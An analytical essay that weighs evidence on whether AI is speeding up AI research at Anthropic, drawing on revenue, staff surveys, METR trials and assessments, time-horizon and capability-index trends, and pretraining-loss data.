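Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favorite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game, since companies that spend more on AI are probably getting something more useful from it.

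Revenue is good evidence that the work has value to someone, but it does not show how many kinds of work Claude does. A company that uses Claude only for programming may spend more on it than a hundred companies that use it for everything else. Revenue rose twelvefold, but its growth slowed from about 144% between the first and second quarters to about 47% between the second and third. At the slower pace, revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year (1.47⁴ ≈ 4.7).

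The US labor market has changed much less. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, although employers cut 6,000 jobs overall, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. The count depends on the reasons companies give, and a company may prefer to blame AI rather than poor sales. It also leaves out jobs that companies never advertised.

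Those missing jobs may be the larger effect so far. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. According to Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. One company had cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Ten companies were hiring more because of AI, mostly to introduce the tools.

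These are Anthropic's own customers, and the researchers chose them for variety rather than to represent the economy. Faisal (2026) adds in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that most uses raised output rather than cutting costs, and that many companies had reduced their use of contractors, especially abroad. US unemployment figures would not show job losses in other countries.

Low unemployment does not rule out a large effect from AI either. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the US economy in 2030 under different assumptions about how capable AI is and how widely people use it. Even in a scenario where AI roughly doubles normal economic growth, unemployment stays within its historical range. Wages and job prospects for knowledge workers suffer only in a scenario where growth is faster than ever before.

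### Why useful technology can spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain the modest effects differently. They argue that a new ability changes the economy only after companies build useful products from it, people learn to use them and organizations change how they work. Each step takes time, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories gained little from electricity at first, when owners simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned whole factories around electricity.

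Several of Anthropic's findings support this argument. Its autonomy study found that people gave agents less independence than the agents could handle, and the companies in *Working with AI* often got the most value from reorganizing jobs, which is slow. Jack Clark and Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, discussed the slower spread of AI through the economy in an interview that The Transcript Desk summarized in *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. They discussed company data and tacit knowledge (what workers know but have never written down) as limits on adoption. Even at Anthropic, agents waiting for a person cause 80% of delays in Claude sessions, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*.

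One reply is that AI needs less new infrastructure than electricity did. Businesses already have computers and internet connections, and agents can do part of the work of adapting their software. The interviews contain some evidence of this. Faisal reports that coding agents let staff in sales, operations and finance build tools that once required a developer. Of about 100 such tools that the researchers could classify, 80% automated something people had done by hand. Anthropic's revenue growth also shows that customers can increase their spending very quickly.

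The January report has more direct evidence on speed. Anthropic compared Claude use per person across US states in August and November 2025 and found that states with low use were catching up. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between a state's use and an equal share shrank by an estimated 11% to 24% in three months. If that continued, half the gap would disappear in roughly 8 to 18 months. Anthropic puts the equivalent figure for important twentieth-century technologies at about 17 years.

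However, three months is a short period, and some of the apparent catching up could be random variation. Anthropic's more careful estimates showed slower and less certain catching up, and it found no sign that countries with low use were catching up. Use per person also doesn't measure how deeply companies have changed. A state can catch up because more people ask Claude to draft emails, while its hospitals and law firms work much as before.

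Narayanan and Kapoor's objection does little to weaken Anthropic's March claim about its models' abilities. But if they are right, those abilities could improve enormously by March 2028 while employment and productivity figures still look fairly ordinary.

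## Speeding up AI development inside Anthropic

The delays that hold back AI in the wider economy should be shortest inside an AI company. Anthropic's staff use new models before customers do, and many can build the tools they lack. By March 2026, Claude was writing most of the company's code, while people still chose the problems and judged the results. This is enough to support the claim that models had begun to speed up AI development. The size of the speedup is much less clear, because Anthropic's most impressive figures measure code, which is only part of research.

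### The steps of AI research

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same text if the easier passages came first. Choosing that question over others is part of the work. The researcher then designs an experiment, perhaps with two small models that differ only in the order of their training text. Someone has to write the code that sorts the text and trains the models, run the training, and diagnose any crashes. Finally, the researcher has to judge the result, because a small difference may be chance and an effect in small models may not appear in larger ones.

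Claude took over the middle of this process first. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's new code in late 2025, according to a July note by METR's Thomas Kwa (2026). Claude also did much of the debugging while engineers watched. In April 2026, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview described the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment" (quoted in Kwa, 2026). Experiment design was only starting to change, and Anthropic published its first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project that same month.

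### The staff study behind the March claim

For the study it linked to in March, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It also analyzed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year.

On average, respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and that it made them 50% more productive. Their estimates for a year earlier were 28% and 20%. About one in seven reported a productivity gain of more than 100%. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

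Interviewees said they gave Claude tasks that were dull, low-stakes or easy to check. They kept strategic decisions for themselves, along with any design that depended on taste or on knowing the company. The survey showed the smallest gains in design and planning. Some people spent more time on a task with Claude than without it, often because they had to clean up its code.

The transcripts show the same shift toward delegation. In the average transcript, the longest chain of actions Claude took without human input grew from 9.8 to 21.2, while the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Planning and designing code grew from 1% of use to almost 10%. However, because of how Anthropic sampled the two months, the data show how the mix of tasks changed but not how much work Claude did in total. The study's closest evidence on model development itself comes from the pre-training team, which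 handles the first and largest stage of training. More than half of that team's Claude Code use went into building new features, and much of this was running extra experiments.

The self-reports have several weaknesses, all of which Anthropic acknowledges. Of the 132 respondents, 68 answered an open invitation on the company's chat system, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to take part. The answers were not anonymous, and employees were rating their own company's product. They also had to remember how productive they had been a year earlier. Anthropic had one figure that did not rely on self-reports, a 67% rise in accepted code changes per engineer per day when its engineers adopted Claude Code, but that also measures quantity.

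Respondents also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. That is about a sixth of all their work (0.59 × 0.27 ≈ 0.16). Much of it was documentation, small repairs and convenient tools that had not been worth the time before. A 50% rise in output that includes such work is probably worth less than a 50% rise in the kind of work they were already doing.

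### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A trial by METR had already given good reason to distrust estimates like these. It ran from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who listed real tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

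That result is now out of date as a measurement of AI tools. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

METR considers even these results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them by hand. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. Some developers ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured, but cannot say by how much.

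METR (2026) asked a language model to estimate how long a skilled engineer would have needed for the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff actually spent. But this covers only the work they chose to give to Claude. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, since finishing a task ten times faster adds little if the task was hardly worth doing.

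### Code and output in the June paper

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute published much larger figures in *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic reports that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before the first release of Claude Code in February 2025. The 80% is probably an undercount, because Anthropic cannot trace every line and some of the remainder is code that other software generates automatically.

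But the share of lines that Claude writes does not measure its share of the work. An engineer who spends a morning diagnosing a bug and then asks Claude to fix it may not write any of the code. The figure also does not separate code for training better models from code for products that Anthropic sells.

Anthropic's engineers each produced, on average, eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the paper's best-known figure. Output per person had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code rather than just suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. This timing makes AI the likely cause. But eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much useful work, and Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

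The paper reports that in April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that would not otherwise have happened, so Claude did not save its employees four years of work.

Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, counting only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. This limit is meant to exclude optional extras. Anthropic expected the true gain to be "somewhat lower", partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and partly because of METR's findings on self-reports.

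*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, explains what the estimate would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would gain as much from Claude as from having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, without getting tired. Redwood Research asks whether Anthropic really believes this. The rise from a 50% gain in August 2025 to a fourfold gain in March 2026 is not a reliable trend, since the two surveys asked different people different questions.

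### What eight times the code is worth

Kwa tried to work out how much more research Anthropic's staff must be doing if they write eight times as much code. He started with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function. If *C* is the amount of code a researcher writes and *N* the amount of everything else, such as thinking, planning and writing, research output is

*Y* = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1 − *β*)

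where *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code grows by a factor *M* and the rest stays the same, output grows by

*U* = *M*^*β*

Kwa set *β* at one half, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research.

The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. Kwa varied how easily one can replace the other, and the answer stayed between about 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range. If code is a poor substitute for thinking, researchers should cut back on coding, so an eightfold rise in code requires an enormous speedup, which frees a lot of time for thinking. Researchers should code nearly all day if it is a good substitute, and then a much smaller speedup explains the same rise. These two effects nearly cancel out when code has grown about 7.4 times,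 which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure.

All of this assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and that each extra line of code is worth as much as the old ones. Kwa doubts both assumptions to some extent. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use AI. If Claude writes 1.83 times as many lines as a person for the same work, the eightfold rise in code shrinks to about 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code, researchers then produce only about 1.8 to 2.1 times as much. People may also write code because it has become fun, or build tools that nobody much needs.

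On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any help with work other than coding. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree. The note quotes a colleague, Nate Rush, who thinks the real increase in useful code might be nearer 2.5 times than eight. By Kwa's formula, that would mean about 1.6 times as much research.

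AI progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because experiments also need compute. Kwa borrows a rough rule from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speedup equals the gain in labor to the power 0.55 times the gain in compute to the power 0.45. If compute stays constant, making researchers 2.83 times as productive makes progress about 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require making them about 3.5 times as productive. The exponents are only estimates, but they help explain how Anthropic could report eight times the code in June after writing in April that AI was still "well short of" doubling its pace of progress.

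### Tests of research skill

The June paper also tests how well Claude does particular parts of research. On the most open-ended programming tasks, where even the engineer is not sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged whether the sessions succeeded, and the rates also depend on what people choose to ask for. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two to three days. This is fairly direct evidence that Claude can speed up the running and debugging step, though Anthropic picked the example.

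For a more controlled comparison, Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

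The rise from 3 to 52 shows that models have become far better at improving code toward a fixed goal, but Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Engineers have already spent years removing waste from the software that trains large models, so there should be much less left to find. In this test, someone has also already chosen the problem and decided what counts as success.

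Claude had more freedom in a project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share recovered of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. For example, if those were 60% and 80%, reaching 65% would recover a quarter of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute.

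The agents designed every experiment themselves, which is the paper's best evidence that Claude could take over that step. But the people had far less time. Two researchers working 40 hours each would have spent about a tenth as many hours as the agents. Humans also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. A clear score lets agents try many ideas and keep whatever works, but most research questions don't have one. Anthropic adds that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells.

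Another test comes closer to measuring research judgment. Anthropic searched Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It found 129, showed models only what had happened up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

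These were moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly, which made it easier for the model to suggest something better. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If those rates held generally, Mythos Preview would beat researchers more than half the time only if the share of their decisions that were bad, *p*, was above about 68% (the point where 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) exceeds 0.5). The improvement between models is more informative than either score, but with 129 moments each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so a 13-point gain is suggestive but not conclusive.

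### Could Claude replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic also relied on staff opinion when it concluded, in its February 2026 risk report, that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research. It based this conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

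METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey. The lowest probability people could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% had to give the same answer. The survey referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave answers that implied a higher chance, and Anthropic followed up with them individually, which may have put some pressure on them to change their minds. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no.

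In its May summary, METR concluded that the survey provided "little evidence about the level of overall risk". It still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because the model had been public for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but METR published it without redactions.

The faults METR found would tend to make Claude look less capable, while the weaknesses of the productivity surveys would tend to make it look more useful. These biases do not simply cancel out, because the surveys asked about different things. METR also objected that a model could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results, progress could be much faster even if people still chose the direction.

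### From March to the end of 2026

By August, Claude was doing more of the work from start to finish. In September, the Institute introduced a measure of this in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully on its own.

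IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, then sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude instance rated how automated it was on a scale from Epoch AI. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as a grading error. But the method can easily miss work that leaves no written trace, such as an idea someone has on a walk. A person who gives Claude a high-level instruction also still chooses the problem.

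Code output seems to have grown even faster. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Both numbers come from 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an AI-written news brief about a securities filing. If the brief is accurate, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter.

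Kwa's simple formula would turn that into 6.7 times as much research. But over the same range of assumptions that gave 2.75 to 2.91 for eight times the code, his equations now give about 3.7 to 12, so at this level the number of lines is almost useless as a guide to the speed of research.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic*, by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), provides better evidence that the new code has some value. They followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), they compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. Engineers were no more likely to delete or undo code written by agents than code written by people. This suggests that the extra code was not simply broken, although useless code can also sit untouched for years. The engineers had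 not adopted agents at random, so those with the most to gain may have started first.

Employees now struggle to keep up with what the agents produce. By August, agents that employees had started themselves were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and in the research organization the figure was 19 hours. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Managing agents has grown from 10% to 22% of work, and the typical employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

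In July, Anthropic still judged Claude Opus 5 "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR later examined internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

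## Measuring whether AI progress has sped up

If Claude makes Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company's models should improve faster than they used to. The best outside estimate comes from METR, which judged in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. This supports the company's statement in March that AI development is accelerating. It supports the forecast less strongly, because the change began months before the announcement. The estimate also varies a lot depending on which scale and models are used, and AI may not have caused the whole speedup.

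### Fast progress and accelerating progress

A car moving at a steady 120 kilometers an hour is fast but isn't accelerating. Speed and acceleration are harder to tell apart in AI because many measures of its progress grow by doubling. A time horizon that starts at *h* and doubles every *d* months reaches *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months.

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows almost elevenfold in two years, to about 130 hours. If it doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in the same period, to 768 hours, which is more than four months of full-time work.

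Both cases count as acceleration when progress is measured in hours, but as steady progress when it is measured in doublings. On the stricter reading of Anthropic's prediction, the doubling time has to shrink. A drop from seven months to four makes progress 1.75 times as fast. Researchers usually plot the logarithm of the horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line and a shrinking doubling time into an upward bend.

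Doubling the length of a task does not always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed the 30-minute mark some time ago, so the small difference in difficulty among shorter tasks cannot explain their recent gains. If anything, it made earlier progress look too fast, which would partly hide a later speedup.

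### Time horizons

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success on a set of tasks, mostly in software, to the logarithm of the time people take to complete them. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A 12-hour horizon means that the model has about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people 12 hours, though it may need much less time to do them.

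At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. In January, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March, she already considered that forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and the model had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Taken literally, these estimates mean that the horizon had doubled in about two months.

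However, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the bottom of that range, the model had hardly improved on Opus 4.5. The two ends are about 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress even at four months per doubling. METR had few very long tasks, and it had often estimated how long people would take on them instead of timing people. The best models were also solving nearly every task in the test. METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for Mythos Preview, so the time horizon could not show how much that model had improved.

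The long-run trend is more reliable than any recent time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, including people's failed attempts. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow, but that error would affect every model equally, so it would move the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had used stronger testers for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

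The doubling time seems to have shortened. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) gave METR's figure as roughly seven months and reported that the latest results suggested a faster trend. By November the usual figure was four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But some of the newest estimates may be too high. Commenters on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the 50% horizon, which used to rise in step with the 80% horizon (the length of task a model completes 80% of the time), had begun to rise faster. One commenter suspected that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.

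*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test that METR released on 20 November, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that capabilities kept growing exponentially on tasks with automatic checks, but that models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, for example, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A four-month doubling time therefore describes work whose results a computer can check, and may not apply to choosing what to research.

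### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not depend on any single test. It combines many benchmarks through item response theory, a method that estimates how able each model is and how hard each test is at the same time. For a math index that it built on similar lines, Epoch AI calculated the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly as

*P* = σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ))

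*θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and with *a* = 1, one more unit of ability raises that to 73%. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the results. Two models can be placed on the same scale even if they were never given the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. Epoch AI rescaled the math index to put Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes it easier to compare with the ECI.

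Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the math index and a programming test called WeirdML. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a finite date. Because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, the study fitted each curve to the early data only, checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added the next result and repeated both steps.

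Progress on three of the four measures had sped up since 2023. A pair of straight lines described the trend best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models began with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other curves predicted almost as well, so the researchers could not determine an exact growth rate.

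Progress stayed steady on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because developers have not focused on training models for such conditions, but the data also included only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reward correct ones in training. Epoch AI warns that the speedup may be less general than it looks.

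This April 2026 study is good evidence that progress accelerated in 2024, but much weaker evidence that progress is still accelerating, because two straight lines that meet at one bend describe a single change of pace.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before developers teach it to reason or use tools, and a lower loss means better prediction. The model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text, and the loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the fragment that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss on a fragment is 0.69 if the model gave it a 50% probability and 0.11 if the model gave it 90%.

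In November 2026, OpenAI published this figure for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in nine months (about 0.12) than in the four years before (about 0.09). The ratio is uncertain, and other ways of fitting the trend give anything from four to ten, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

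OpenAI may have been catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In that case, OpenAI could have applied a backlog of ordinary human research and unused computing power within a few months, and if it did, the recent rate will probably not last. Averaged over the whole period, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, roughly a quarter of the recent rate.

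Anthropic's loss curve, which the company published on 4 December, is a partial check. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. We would expect a difference like this if the catch-up explanation were right. But the two companies used different texts, so nobody can compare the curves directly.

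The break in OpenAI's data does not appear in the ECI or METR's capability index. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which can raise benchmark scores while loss barely moves. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward models for good results. He adds that large-scale reinforcement learning raised ECI scores considerably but hardly changed loss. A sevenfold faster fall in loss therefore does not mean that models are becoming useful seven times as fast.

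### The jump at Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, called AECI, which includes internal benchmarks. Up to Opus 4.6, the scores of its best models rose in a nearly straight line. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later, scored 5.8 points above that line. At the earlier rate of about 13.6 points a year, that is about five months ahead of the trend.

The size of the acceleration depended heavily on where Anthropic placed the bend. Placing it at Opus 4.5 meant that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. Placing it one model later, at Opus 4.6, raised the factor to 4.3, because one exceptional model determined almost the whole new line. Anthropic attributed the jump to human research and did not share details.

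Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement and scored only a point above the old trend line. This suggested that the jump might have been a one-time gain from a new and larger type of model, though in April nobody outside Anthropic had enough data to tell. Because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, its score does not show that progress at the frontier had slowed again.

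### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had better data by the autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, but did not test the unreleased models themselves. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

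Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is the AECI, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, gave results from 1.1, which would hardly count as acceleration, to 2.9, which would mean nearly three years of progress in one. METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

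The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case 1.9 would be the better guide to real ability.

Even a 1.9-fold speedup would not satisfy the most literal reading of Anthropic's prediction, in which models improve more in two years than in the previous five. If progress had stayed at the old rate for all five earlier years, it would have to average more than 2.5 times that rate over the next two. Progress on the AECI scale would therefore have to speed up further before March 2028. If progress is instead measured in hours of human work, the same models could easily satisfy the prediction, because it is enough for those hours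 to keep doubling at a steady rate.

METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing at roughly 1.2 times the old rate (1 + 0.2 × 0.9). METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the speedup began.

The interviews suggested how AI might help. Brinsa describes one researcher who said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup, and staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research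 right now* that researchers' output would have to increase perhaps tenfold to double the pace of progress.

Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, along with other evidence. METR says that Anthropic wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Outsiders can examine the AECI trend themselves, but they have to trust METR's judgment about the role of AI.

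### Anthropic's August estimate

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

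The August and November estimates hardly differ numerically, since METR's 1.9 is also less than two. Anthropic's public wording was accurate but left out how close the company was to a doubling, which its own safety policy describes as dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

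Anthropic's figures for individual models were in the same range. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 from documents Anthropic published with two of its models. Ryan Greenblatt, whose rule for converting labor into progress Kwa used, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Other explanations for the speedup

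More computing power is the simplest alternative explanation. Developers have used more compute for each generation of models for years, so the old trend already includes that growth, and compute can explain an acceleration only if its growth has sped up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled this out for Anthropic's training compute. METR saw the company's internal figures, so its conclusion deserves more weight than outside guesses, but the public cannot repeat the check.

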